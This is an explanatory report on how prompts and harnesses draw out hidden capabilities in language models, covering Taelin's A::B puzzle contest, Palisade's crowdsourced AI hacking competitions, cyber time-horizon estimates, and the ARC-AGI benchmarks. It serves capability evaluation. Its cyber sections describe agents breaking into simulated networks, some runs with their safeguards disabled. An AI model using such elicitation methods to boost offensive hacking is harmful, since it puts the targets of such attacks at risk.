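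Context windows have grown since 2023. Bansal checked the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in October 2026 for *LLM context window*, a guide from a company that sells memory software, and found that their hosted models reach about 1 million tokens. Users still can't raise that limit themselves, as they can with an open-weight model.

Models still have trouble using all the text that fits in their context windows. In 2025 Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, reported on AbsenceBench, which tests whether a model given a text and an incomplete copy can identify what is missing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.4 on sequences but 30.9 on code changes. Newer models have improved, but the problem remains, as GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with Pham and colleagues' packet of memos shows.

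Access to the weights also means that the developer can't undo what users discover. A company that runs its model as a service can change the model's limits or shut it down. In their letter, Hawley and Blumenthal warned that open models, once public, would always be available to people who wanted to misuse them. Users can also keep improving a model they have downloaded. A person who downloaded LLaMA in March 2023 could apply YaRN to the same file in September. Developers deciding whether to release weights therefore also have to allow for methods that nobody has found yet.

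## A $10,000 bet that no prompt could solve a puzzle, 2024

In an April 2024 contest, the programmer Victor Taelin offered $10,000 to anyone who could get a language model to solve a puzzle by changing only the prompt. Unlike LLaMA's users, entrants could not change the model itself.

The contest grew out of a post on X in which Taelin presented "a simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". By GPTs he meant all transformer-based language models, not just OpenAI's. The play-money prediction market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* quotes the post. Taelin wrote that most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute, but that every existing AI failed. He took this as proof that such models can't reason outside their training data and will never develop new science.

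### The puzzle

Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, gives the rules of a system he calls A::B. It has four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. (He calls them tokens, but they are not the tokens a language model reads.) A puzzle is a row of these symbols. Wherever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, one of four rules applies:

- A# #A disappears;
- B# #B disappears;
- A# #B becomes #B A#;
- B# #A becomes #A B#.

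The solver keeps applying the rules until no # signs face each other. Taelin's short example takes three steps:

1. B# A# #B #A B# becomes B# #B A# #A B#, because A# and #B swap places.
2. B# #B disappears, which leaves A# #A B#.
3. A# #A disappears, which leaves the answer, B#.

The solver only has to apply the rules without mistakes. Planning is unnecessary because any order of legal steps leads to the same answer in the same number of steps. Each symbol has its # on one side only, so it can't belong to two facing pairs at once, and rewriting one pair never interferes with another.

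Longer rows give more chances to make a mistake. The 12-symbol row that needs the most swaps is six A# followed by six #B. Every A# has to pass every #B, which takes 36 swaps. For 20 symbols the maximum is 100. Taelin put the average for random 12-symbol rows at six steps.

### From seven symbols to twelve

The original post ended with a row of seven symbols, A# B# B# #A B# #A #B, whose answer is #A B# B#. Many readers thought this row was the challenge. Taelin replied that it was only an example, apologised for the confusion, and conceded that GPTs can solve rows of that length. There are only about 16,000 of them, he noted, so a prompt could simply list all the answers. (It couldn't within the 8,000 tokens that his contest allowed, but the point about small numbers is fair.)

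He then based the contest on random rows of 12 symbols, of which there are nearly 17 million. Some people accused him of unfairly changing the challenge. The accusation had some merit, since his post had invited readers to show people "this prompt", which included the seven-symbol row. But the new test was much better because random rows are effectively held-out tasks, so an entrant can't just adjust a prompt until it happens to work on one known row.

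Taelin, in *A::B Prompting Challenge*, set these conditions:

- Entrants could choose any public transformer model released before the contest. He recommended two versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.
- The prompt could contain anything, including code and worked examples, up to 8,000 tokens.
- The model had to answer in one go, using at most 32,000 tokens.
- Fine-tuning, internet access and running code were all forbidden.
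- A prompt had to solve 45 of 50 random rows.

The pass mark of 45 out of 50 was strict enough to exclude most lucky winners, since a prompt that solved 80% of rows in the long run would reach it only about one time in twenty. Entrants posted a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from the text, to prove when they had written it without revealing its contents. The deadline was 10 April.

Taelin's original prompt already contained the rules, a worked example and an instruction to compute the answer "step by step", so the entrants had to find something more than a simple request for a chain of thought.

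### How fast the prompts improved

The first attempts with leading models succeeded only about 10% of the time, but entrants passed 90% within 48 hours, according to the news digest *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*. One entrant, dzhng (2024), opened a code repository for an attempt, *Impossible prompt challenge*, on 7 April, three days before the deadline. Taelin wrote "The challenge has been beaten" in a final update to his rules and named the winner as Bob (@futuristfrog on X). Traders on the prediction market said the solution used Claude 3 Opus.

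The elicitation gap was therefore about 80 percentage points, though the 10% is a rough figure for various early attempts, not a measured default score for Claude. In Gwern's toy model, every step must be right for the answer to be right. Over six steps, a 10% success rate means that the language model gets each step right about 68% of the time, while a 90% rate requires about 98%. To produce this gain, the winning prompt needed to make a simple operation much more reliable, but it didn't need to add a new skill.

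Taelin also offered $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that solved at least 10 of 12 test rows of varying difficulty. This was an easier standard, which a prompt that solved 70% of rows on average would meet about a quarter of the time. A user called choltha won with an entry that cost $2.76 for the 12 rows at Claude 3 Opus's prices. choltha said the prompt was essentially the work of another user, aniemerg.

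ismellpillows reported a cheaper entry that got 11 of 12 answers correct for $1.85, using the original GPT-4 of March 2023. choltha objected that ismellpillows had posted the test results after the deadline. ismellpillows replied that they had posted the hash in time, and quoted a rule that awarded the prize to the cheapest prompt among those submitted by Wednesday. By that wording ismellpillows should have won, but they didn't press the claim and congratulated choltha.

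The losing entry is more interesting for judging latent capabilities because GPT-4 was more than a year old and its weights had not changed, whereas Claude 3 Opus had been out for only about five weeks. Neither model's age is much evidence of how hard the capability was to find, because people could only start looking when Taelin posted the puzzle.

Settings also affected the scores. When a commenter tested IronChariot's entry, it got 8 out of 12 right. One of the four failures was a wrong answer. In the other three, the model reached its output limit of 4,096 tokens before it finished. Taelin's rules allowed 32,000 tokens, but entrants were also bound by the output limit of the model they chose.

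### What the prompts changed

One trader on the prediction market called the winning prompt "comically long and verbose" for such a simple problem. choltha's entry was long too. It used 108,128 input tokens and 15,211 output tokens over the 12 rows, or roughly 9,000 in and 1,300 out per row. That is above the 8,000-token limit by Anthropic's count, though another company's tokenizer might have given a lower number.

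Several people replaced the puzzle's symbols. A# and #A contain the same two characters in a different order, and a model may receive them in pieces that don't match the puzzle's symbols. This makes it harder to see which # signs face each other. ismellpillows's successful entry used replacement symbols. A trader on the prediction market changed the four symbols to A, B, C and D and added some instructions. In a single trial, GPT-4 then made only one mistake, in the second step.

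cschubiner, in *VictorTaelin prompt challenge*, published a prompt for the seven-symbol row that shows another approach. It writes #A as %A and #B as %B, so a rule applies only where # meets %. It warns the model that A# B# is not a valid pair. Then it makes the model fill in a form at every step:

1. propose two replacements, score each for how well it shortens the row, and check that it is legal;
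2. explain which one is better;
3. write out the new row;
4. say whether any more rules apply.

The check for legality and the full copy of the row probably help, because they give the model a chance to catch a mistake before it spreads. The scores for shortening are wasted effort, since every legal order takes the same number of steps. The prompt's example also contains a typo. cschubiner published the prompt without a success rate, so readers can't tell from it which instructions mattered.

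Worked examples were also common. In tests with Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, choltha put a series of solved rows before the new one. After the contest, a commenter called mateon1 suggested a more elaborate version, which told the model to act as a Linux terminal running a Python program. The prompt included the program, which contained the rules and a loop, followed by a sample of its output with every replacement marked in brackets. No code ran, so the model had to continue the text as if the program were running.

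### Did the model solve it, or did the entrants?

The contest result may mean that the models could follow the procedure all along and Taelin's prompt failed to bring this ability out, or that the entrants worked out an algorithm and the model only executed it.

The second reading gives the entrants too much credit for the algorithm. Taelin's own prompt already included the instructions to find a facing pair, apply the rule, and repeat. These instructions were complete, since the order of the steps doesn't matter. The entrants improved how the model carried them out, which was also what was in dispute, because Taelin had argued that GPTs would never be able to perform long symbolic manipulations.

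Much of the success also seems to have depended on the model. choltha couldn't get Sonnet to 10 out of 12, even after several changes to the prompt. mateon1's imitation program failed on two versions of Mixtral, an open-weight model, which kept rewriting pairs such as A# A# that no rule covers, even though the prompt included the complete algorithm and an example of its use. mateon1 had spent only ten minutes on that prompt, however, so a better one might have worked.

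The models usually failed with the prompts that people tried first, so it would still be too much to say that they could always solve the puzzle. People had to notice the typical mistakes and write thousands of tokens of guidance, specific to A::B, to prevent them. Taelin complained that a child can learn a new system from a short description, and a prompt full of solved examples doesn't show that a model can do the same. The general instruction "Let's think step by step" had been more convincing in this respect.

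The first reading is right that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had a latent capability to apply the rules reliably for dozens of steps. The second is right that people designed the format that made this possible. The contest didn't test whether a model could have designed the format.

Some apparent successes weren't real solutions. One entrant submitted a prompt that had worked in ChatGPT, but the row offered as evidence had no facing # signs, so the correct answer was to copy it. When choltha pointed this out, the entrant tried a harder row and ChatGPT got it right, but apparently by running code, which the rules banned.

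### Twenty symbols and beyond

Taelin gave up the claim about 12 symbols but kept the prediction, made in his rules, that no GPT would ever handle 20-symbol rows without running code. He said he had chosen 12 to make a solution possible. He argued that a careful person could do the 100 operations of the hardest 20-symbol row almost without fail. As evidence, he cited the human calculators of the Mathematical Tables Project, who multiplied 20-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy.

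The toy model shows why the extra length seemed safe to him. A prompt that just reached 90% accuracy over six steps would complete 100 steps correctly about 17% of the time. To match the human calculators' 99% over 100 steps, a model would need to get 99.99% of individual steps right.

Traders on the prediction market bet on whether GPT-5 would consistently solve rows of at least 20 symbols, and at one point they put the chance at 79%. The market's conditions were stricter than Taelin's in one respect, because GPT-5 had to succeed with the wording of his original post. The bet was therefore on the default score rather than the elicited score that the contest had been about. One trader doubted that GPT-5 could improve on Opus enough to succeed without a specially written prompt.

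By 2025, developers had narrowed that difference by training models to reason. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 100 kinds of automatically generated puzzles, giving them no worked examples. On the hard settings, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.5% and 59.5%. Llama 4 Maverick, the best general-purpose model they list, scored 41.5%.

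Longer or more complex puzzles remained a problem. o3-mini's accuracy on algorithmic puzzles fell by 25.6% between the easy and hard settings, and DeepSeek-R1's fell by 27.9%. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that models may be applying learned templates instead of robust strategies. But accuracy can fall steeply even if a model's strategy stays the same, because small errors add up over more steps.

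Apple's researchers found a sharper drop in 2025 with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* reports that Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight. The shortest solution takes 127 moves with seven discs and 255 with eight. If the errors had been independent, a success rate near 80% at seven discs would have fallen only to about 64% at eight, so independent errors can't fully explain the drop. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, said the models still failed when the researchers gave them the algorithm.

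Those results suggest that executing a known procedure is not trivial for a language model. They also suggest that Taelin's 20-symbol limit is far too low. Claude often got through 127 moves of a puzzle in which a legal move can be wrong. A 20-symbol row never needs more than 100 steps, and any legal step works.

Taelin's wider argument, that proving hard theorems requires long reasoning and that GPTs would never be capable of it, has held up less well. In March 2026 Willison quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had just learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem Knuth had been working on for several weeks. An earlier Claude Opus model had beaten the A::B challenge two years before.

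## Hacking competitions open to anyone's AI agent, 2025

In March 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, offered prizes to outsiders whose AI agents did well in a hacking competition, and then invited them to a second one. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report both events in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They wanted to know whether teams competing for money could find abilities that a single in-house team would miss.

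### A hidden string as a verifier

Both events were capture-the-flag contests, or CTFs, which security professionals and students use for practice. Each challenge hides a unique string, called the flag, that a contestant can find only by solving a security puzzle. The organiser's computer compares the submitted string with the right one, so marking is instant and needs no judge. An agent is unlikely to guess a long flag, so making many attempts doesn't inflate its score.

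A flag alone doesn't show how much of the work the model did and how much its user did, as Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*. In their yearly contest, they require conversation logs or a full record of the agent's actions, and give no points for a correct flag without the steps that lead to it. Petrov and Volkov describe their entrants' agents as fully autonomous but don't report a check of this kind.

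### Two scores that were too low

Palisade became interested because early results on two benchmarks had made models look much weaker than they were. *InterCode* (2023) introduced a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students, and GPT-4 solved 40 of them. Petrov and Volkov write that five weeks of elicitation raised the success rate from 40% to 92% with GPT-4o.

That comparison mixes two models. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, left out 15 tasks that were broken or that their agents had no means of solving. On the other 85, GPT-4o solved 26 (31%) with the original harness and one attempt per task, and 79 (93%) with their improved harness and up to five attempts. Its elicitation gap was therefore about 62 points, which is larger than the published comparison implies.

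The original harness showed the model only its last five actions and cut each result to 500 characters. Letting GPT-4o try each task ten times raised the number it solved from 26 to 43. Turtayev and colleagues gave the model its full history, installed the programs it kept trying to use, and had it write a thought before each action. Their best agent, which used another OpenAI model, o1-preview, for planning, solved 81 tasks. Most of the gain beyond 43 came from these ordinary fixes. When the researchers undid one fix at a time, the total never fell below 73.

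Turtayev and colleagues also worried that the model had seen the answers in training. An agent told to submit flags without solving anything got nine right, though seven of these took only a turn or two and may have been easy. Excluding all nine, GPT-4o still solved at least 70 of the remaining 76 tasks. A bigger weakness is that they improved the harness on the same tasks they used for the final score. With no held-out tasks, some of the gain may be specific to this benchmark.

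The other benchmark was Meta's CyberSecEval 2, published in April 2024, which tests whether models can find and trigger memory errors in small programs. The model received a whole program and had to reply with only an answer, so it could not reason in writing or test its idea. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, published results from Naptime, a harness that let models reason at length, search the code, run Python and a debugger, and check their answers automatically. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, where a program writes past the space set aside for its data, and from 24% to 76% on more complex memory errors.

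Glazunov and Brand also reran the plain prompt with more attempts, which helps to separate the causes. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores, where 1.00 is perfect:

| Task type | Plain prompt, 1 attempt | Plain prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory errors, better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
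| The same, with an easy shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The harness clearly improved results on buffer overflows, since one attempt with Naptime beat twenty without it. The result on advanced memory errors is much less impressive than it first looks. GPT-4 Turbo had started at 16%, not 24%, and better crash detection alone doubled that to 32%. Many of the test programs also contained an unintended and very easy way to crash them, so a crash, though easy to verify, didn't prove that the model had found the flaw being tested. With that shortcut removed and twenty attempts allowed on both sides, Naptime's advantage was 23 points.

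The harness also couldn't make up for a weak model. With twenty attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflows without Naptime and 0.21 with it. Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, then 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence describing the task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have reportedly used harnesses to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release testing had measured.

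### Nineteen challenges out of twenty

Palisade held the first event, AI vs. Humans, on 14–16 March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. The event offered 20 challenges over 48 hours and $7,500 in prizes, and 403 teams registered. To make entry easy for AI teams, the organisers chose only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges (reverse engineering means working out what a finished program does without its source code). Agents could solve every challenge on their own computer.

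The organisers tried to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half the challenges, based on how their React&Plan agent from the InterCode work had performed on older tasks. Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges.

| Agent | First event, solved of 20 | Place | Second event, solved of 62 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
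| FCT | 19 | 30 | did not enter | – |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 | did not enter | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | did not enter | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | did not enter | – |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade's Aider | did not enter | – | 3 | 2,953 |

React&Plan solved 14 challenges instead of the expected ten or so. So about four of the best agents' nine unexpected successes came from challenges being easier than the organisers intended, and five from the agents being better than React&Plan. Those agents may have had newer models as well as better harnesses. Petrov and Volkov don't list the models or give default scores on the same challenges, so nobody can calculate an elicitation gap from this event.

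The organisers write that the result "highlights the power of crowdsourcing", but their own second entry makes that doubtful. That entry was Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, with a prompt for CTF challenges, and it solved as many challenges as any outsider's agent. The contest did correct the organisers' forecast, but a commercial product with a suitable prompt would have done so too.

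The outside success that took the least work came from a competitor called imperturbable, who spent 17 hours on an agent made from Claude Code and a modified research harness. Most of the prompt changes were meant to stop the model from guessing flags, make it inspect the files before choosing a strategy, or point it to tools it found easier to use. The startup team CAI spent about 500 hours on its own harness. Both solved 19 challenges, but CAI ranked 13 places higher because faster teams won ties.

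A small accident could also lower an agent's ranking by several places. Anthropic entered Claude, but the researcher in charge was moving into a new flat and started it 32 minutes late. Claude came 30th, which suggests it was the entry listed as FCT. Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five of eight AI teams solved 19 challenges. This differs from Palisade's count, apparently because it includes a team missing from Palisade's table. In both counts, no AI team solved all 20 challenges, while nineteen human teams did. The challenge that no AI team solved was also the hardest for humans, and only about 14% of human teams solved it. Because so many agents tied at 19, the event couldn't show what difference CAI's extra 483 hours had made.

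### A harder contest a week later

Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's annual competition, ran from 21 to 26 March with 62 challenges of many kinds. CAI solved 20, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two thirds of the challenges required connecting to remote machines, which they hadn't designed their harness to do.

That can't be the whole explanation, because about 20 challenges needed no remote machine, and Palisade's Claude Code solved at most five of them after solving 19 of 20 the week before. The local challenges were probably also harder, or of kinds that suited the agent less well. CAI's long preparation may have helped here, where a harness had to work in unfamiliar conditions, but imperturbable didn't enter, so only the first event allows a comparison between 17 hours of preparation and 500.

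Anthropic saw the effect of tools more directly that month at picoCTF's 2025 competition. Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher typed the challenges into a chat window. It did far better with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools.

### What the ranks and the crowd amounted to

According to Palisade's summary, the best agent finished in the top 5% of all registered teams at the first event and the top 10% at the second. Only 158 of the 403 teams at the first event solved anything, and CAI's 20th place was in the top 13% of those. At the second event, Cyber Apocalypse, 3,994 teams solved at least one challenge, and CAI finished in about the top 21% of them. These stricter figures are better measures of an agent's ability because they exclude teams that never played.

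Even those figures depend on which teams enter. In April 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in PlaidCTF and the DEF CON CTF qualifier, two of the hardest contests, and Claude solved no challenges in either. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none.

The events also drew few AI teams. Palisade invited nine startups that sell AI hacking tools, expecting them to welcome the publicity, but none accepted. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such companies already have customers or can prove themselves in other ways. Palisade also invited three researchers and two leading AI developers, and one of each accepted. CAI and a few individuals came forward on their own. At Cyber Apocalypse, three of the four agents belonged to Palisade, so only one came from an outside team. Open contests are supposed to benefit from many people trying different things, but neither event tested this well.

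Petrov and Volkov nevertheless propose "elicitation bounties", prizes for whoever gets the best performance out of AI on a task. Organisers already hold hundreds of CTFs a year, so a sponsor would mainly have to pay for prizes and coordination. The price looks low partly because entrants supplied their own labour. $7,500 comes to less than $15 an hour even when divided by only the 517 hours that CAI and imperturbable reported. CAI presumably had other reasons to build its harness as well, and a sponsor who needs work that nobody is already doing would probably have to pay more.

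Palisade calls AI vs. Humans the first event of its kind, which is true mainly of the live race between autonomous agents and experienced human teams. Xi and colleagues' contest had invited people to solve CTF challenges with language models since 2023. But it wasn't an elicitation bounty in the same sense, because in 2025 it gave only 30% of the marks for solving challenges and 50% for creativity.

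### Later contests had no trouble finding entrants

A Hack The Box contest called NeuroGrid had 120 active AI teams and 958 active human teams by November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that one human team completed all 36 challenges, while the best AI team completed 32. People supervised the AI teams, so these figures measure the combined performance of models and their users.

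The models had also improved. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports another Palisade experiment, in which GPT-5 came 25th in one of the year's hardest contests, one place behind the world's third-ranked team and ahead of 93% of the human entrants. According to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), the winners of the 2026 BSidesSF contest ran several models at once and used another to pass useful discoveries between them. They then published the whole agent, so their next rivals could start from it. Include Security adds that AI still couldn't solve most challenges at the hardest contests without human help.

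This success weakens one advantage that Petrov and Volkov saw in Palisade's method, that a place among human teams is easier to interpret than a benchmark score. In Hack The Box's 2026 competition for company teams, 17 of the top 25 used AI agents. A player who had competed for a leading international team argues in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. A sponsor can still find out which agent solves the most challenges, but will need separate human teams working without AI for comparison.

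### From one hour to more than a working day

Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a time horizon, a measure developed by the research non-profit METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. The method fits a curve to successes and failures, which can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time people need, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. If *β* is 1, it is one third for tasks twice as long and 80% for tasks a quarter as long.

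Their answer was about one hour. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports 78 minutes when measured against the top 1% of human teams. The human times are rough. Hack The Box starts the clock when a player first opens a challenge and stops it when the player submits the flag, so the times include meals and work on other challenges. It also records no time for players who never found the flag, which makes hard challenges look quicker than they are.

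*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) described an earlier estimate of only six minutes for the best models. Peters had given each model a single attempt, whereas the contest entrants had days to tune and rerun their agents. Elicitation can't explain all of the tenfold difference, because Peters used other tasks and his human times relied heavily on AI estimates. But the difference does show that a horizon means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

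The 2026 figures are much higher and depend just as much on conditions. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens per task, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with ten million tokens. Part of that rise may have come from the second attempt rather than the larger token budget.

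Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, uses a stricter threshold of 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models, but acknowledges that it understates their capabilities. Without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

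AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% on longer exercises against simulated company and industrial networks. This required no special skill from the operator, so an evaluator can find such gains without a contest by allowing more tokens in the test.

These exercises have also become harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) described a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol's failures don't show that it can't break in, since it might succeed with a better harness or a larger budget. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues suggest in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that tests may now need defenders who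 fight back.

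## The ARC puzzle benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, tests how well a system handles problems unlike any it has encountered, whereas security contests reward skills that people can practise on old challenges. François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the first version in 2019 and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series. In 2024 and again in 2026, outsiders used released models to get scores many times higher than the first published ones.

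A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version. Language models did badly at first, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024, according to Chollet's figures, quoted in Willison (2024).

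### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), reported a score ten times as high with the same model. Instead of asking GPT-4o for the answer, he asked it for programs that might produce the answer:

1. He showed GPT-4o the puzzle as an image and as text, with lists of the cells that each coloured shape occupied.
2. He had it reason about the rule and write a Python program to carry it out, about 5,000 times per puzzle.
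3. He ran every program on the example pairs, picked 12 near misses, and showed GPT-4o what each had produced. It then wrote about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. He took the programs that got every example right, and submitted the three answers they produced most often.

Greenblatt's method tests each program on the puzzle's example pairs, so most of GPT-4o's programs can be wrong as long as one among the thousands is correct. A program can fit three examples and still get the new grid wrong, so Greenblatt added the vote. The test uses only information that every solver can see.

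He measured how much each part contributed, on 100 public test puzzles that he had not used while developing the method.

| Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1,024 from the first prompt | 25% |
| 1,024 from the best prompt | 30% |
| 2,048 from the best prompt | 34% |
| 5,120 from four prompts | 37% |
| The same, plus about 3,000 corrected programs | 50% |

Doubling the number of programs added only about three points. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without corrections would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with the best prompt, or 1.5 million with the first. Part of the difficulty was that GPT-4o couldn't reliably read the colours in images of more than 12 by 12 cells. The text descriptions let it work on puzzles it would otherwise have misread.

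Readers soon disputed the claim of "SoTA" (state of the art) in Greenblatt's title. He had compared his 50% on the public puzzles with a previous record of 34% on a private set. The earlier system had scored at least 52% on the public puzzles. Greenblatt accepted the correction and wrote that he wouldn't have claimed the record if he had known. He had also used more than 1,000 times as much computing per puzzle as earlier entrants. The work took six days but cost about $40,000 in model usage fees.

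ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists his method at 43% on a semi-private set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but sends to companies' models for testing. That probably beat the old record, though readers at the time couldn't tell whether the semi-private puzzles were as hard as the earlier private ones. The result makes it unlikely that GPT-4o succeeded by remembering the public puzzles, which were on GitHub and almost certainly in its training data. If Chollet's 5% refers to comparable puzzles, GPT-4o's elicitation gap was about 38 points.

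Some readers thought the credit belonged to Greenblatt, who had studied the benchmark and devised a procedure that wouldn't transfer to other kinds of problem. He replied that giving a model examples and many tries doesn't mean doing its thinking for it. He is right about the rules of the individual puzzles. GPT-4o had to work these out itself, because the procedure didn't supply them and the best of several thousand random programs would almost never work. But treating the puzzles as programming problems was Greenblatt's idea, and his code ran and ranked the programs.

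Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% on the semi-private set in December 2024 by applying a genetic algorithm to programs written by a language model. A genetic algorithm builds each round of candidates from the best of the previous round, so the method extends Greenblatt's single round of corrections. ARC Prize lists its cost as $2,900. Greenblatt's $40,000 included a lot of experimenting, so the real saving was probably smaller than the difference between the two figures. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in 2025, Berman scored 29.4% by evolving plain-language instructions instead of code.

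Two days after Berman's 2024 entry, Chollet announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. o3, which OpenAI had trained on the benchmark's public training puzzles, had overtaken the best harness for older models.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the static puzzles of earlier versions with turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has up to five keys and an undo, and can click any cell, but isn't told what these controls do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for evaluating companies' models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least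 two of them finished.

The score, called relative human action efficiency, depends on how few actions the player needs. If the median person who finished a level took *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the AI's score for that level is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose an AI completes the first three levels of a six-level game, matching the median person on levels 1 and 3 but taking twice as many actions on level 2. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 1, and the six weights add up to 21, so the game scores (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3)/21, or about 21%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

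A score of 100% is therefore a demanding standard. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average human tester scored 48%.

Official tests also stop an agent once it takes five times as many actions as the median person on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since finishing a level that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a player can reach later levels only by finishing earlier ones. An agent that needed six times the median on level 1 would therefore lose nearly the whole score for the game, even if it would have played the later levels as well as a person.

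At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The prompt told the models only that they were playing a game, that they should win, and that their full reply to each turn would be available on the next turn.

Newer models did no better at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's staff read 160 replays and found that the models sometimes worked out what a single action did but not the rules of the whole game, and sometimes finished a level without learning anything useful for the next. They attributed these failures to the models, but OpenAI later traced part of the problem to the test harness.

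### The community leaderboard

Within a day of the benchmark's release, the company Symbolica announced the first much higher score, achieved with its own harness, in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*. In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv passed on the company's statement that the harness wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at its prompts. The headline also compared scores on different sets of games, since the 36% came from the public games and the near-zero scores from the semi-private ones.

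ARC Prize keeps harness results on the separate community leaderboard, where entrants report their own scores on the public games. The table lists the main entries up to the end of July 2026. The leaderboard doesn't list base models, so the table includes a system's base model only where a paper about the system names it.

| Date in 2026 | System | Base model | Score | Listed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
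| 13 March | Read-Grep-Bash Agent | not stated | 50.2% | – |
| 14 April | Human Intelligence Harness (ARC Prize) | not stated | 95.3% | – |
| 4 May | DreamTeam | not stated | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| 15 May | OpenClaw (adapted by ARC Prize) | not stated | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| 1 July | OPINE-World | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | $1,040 |
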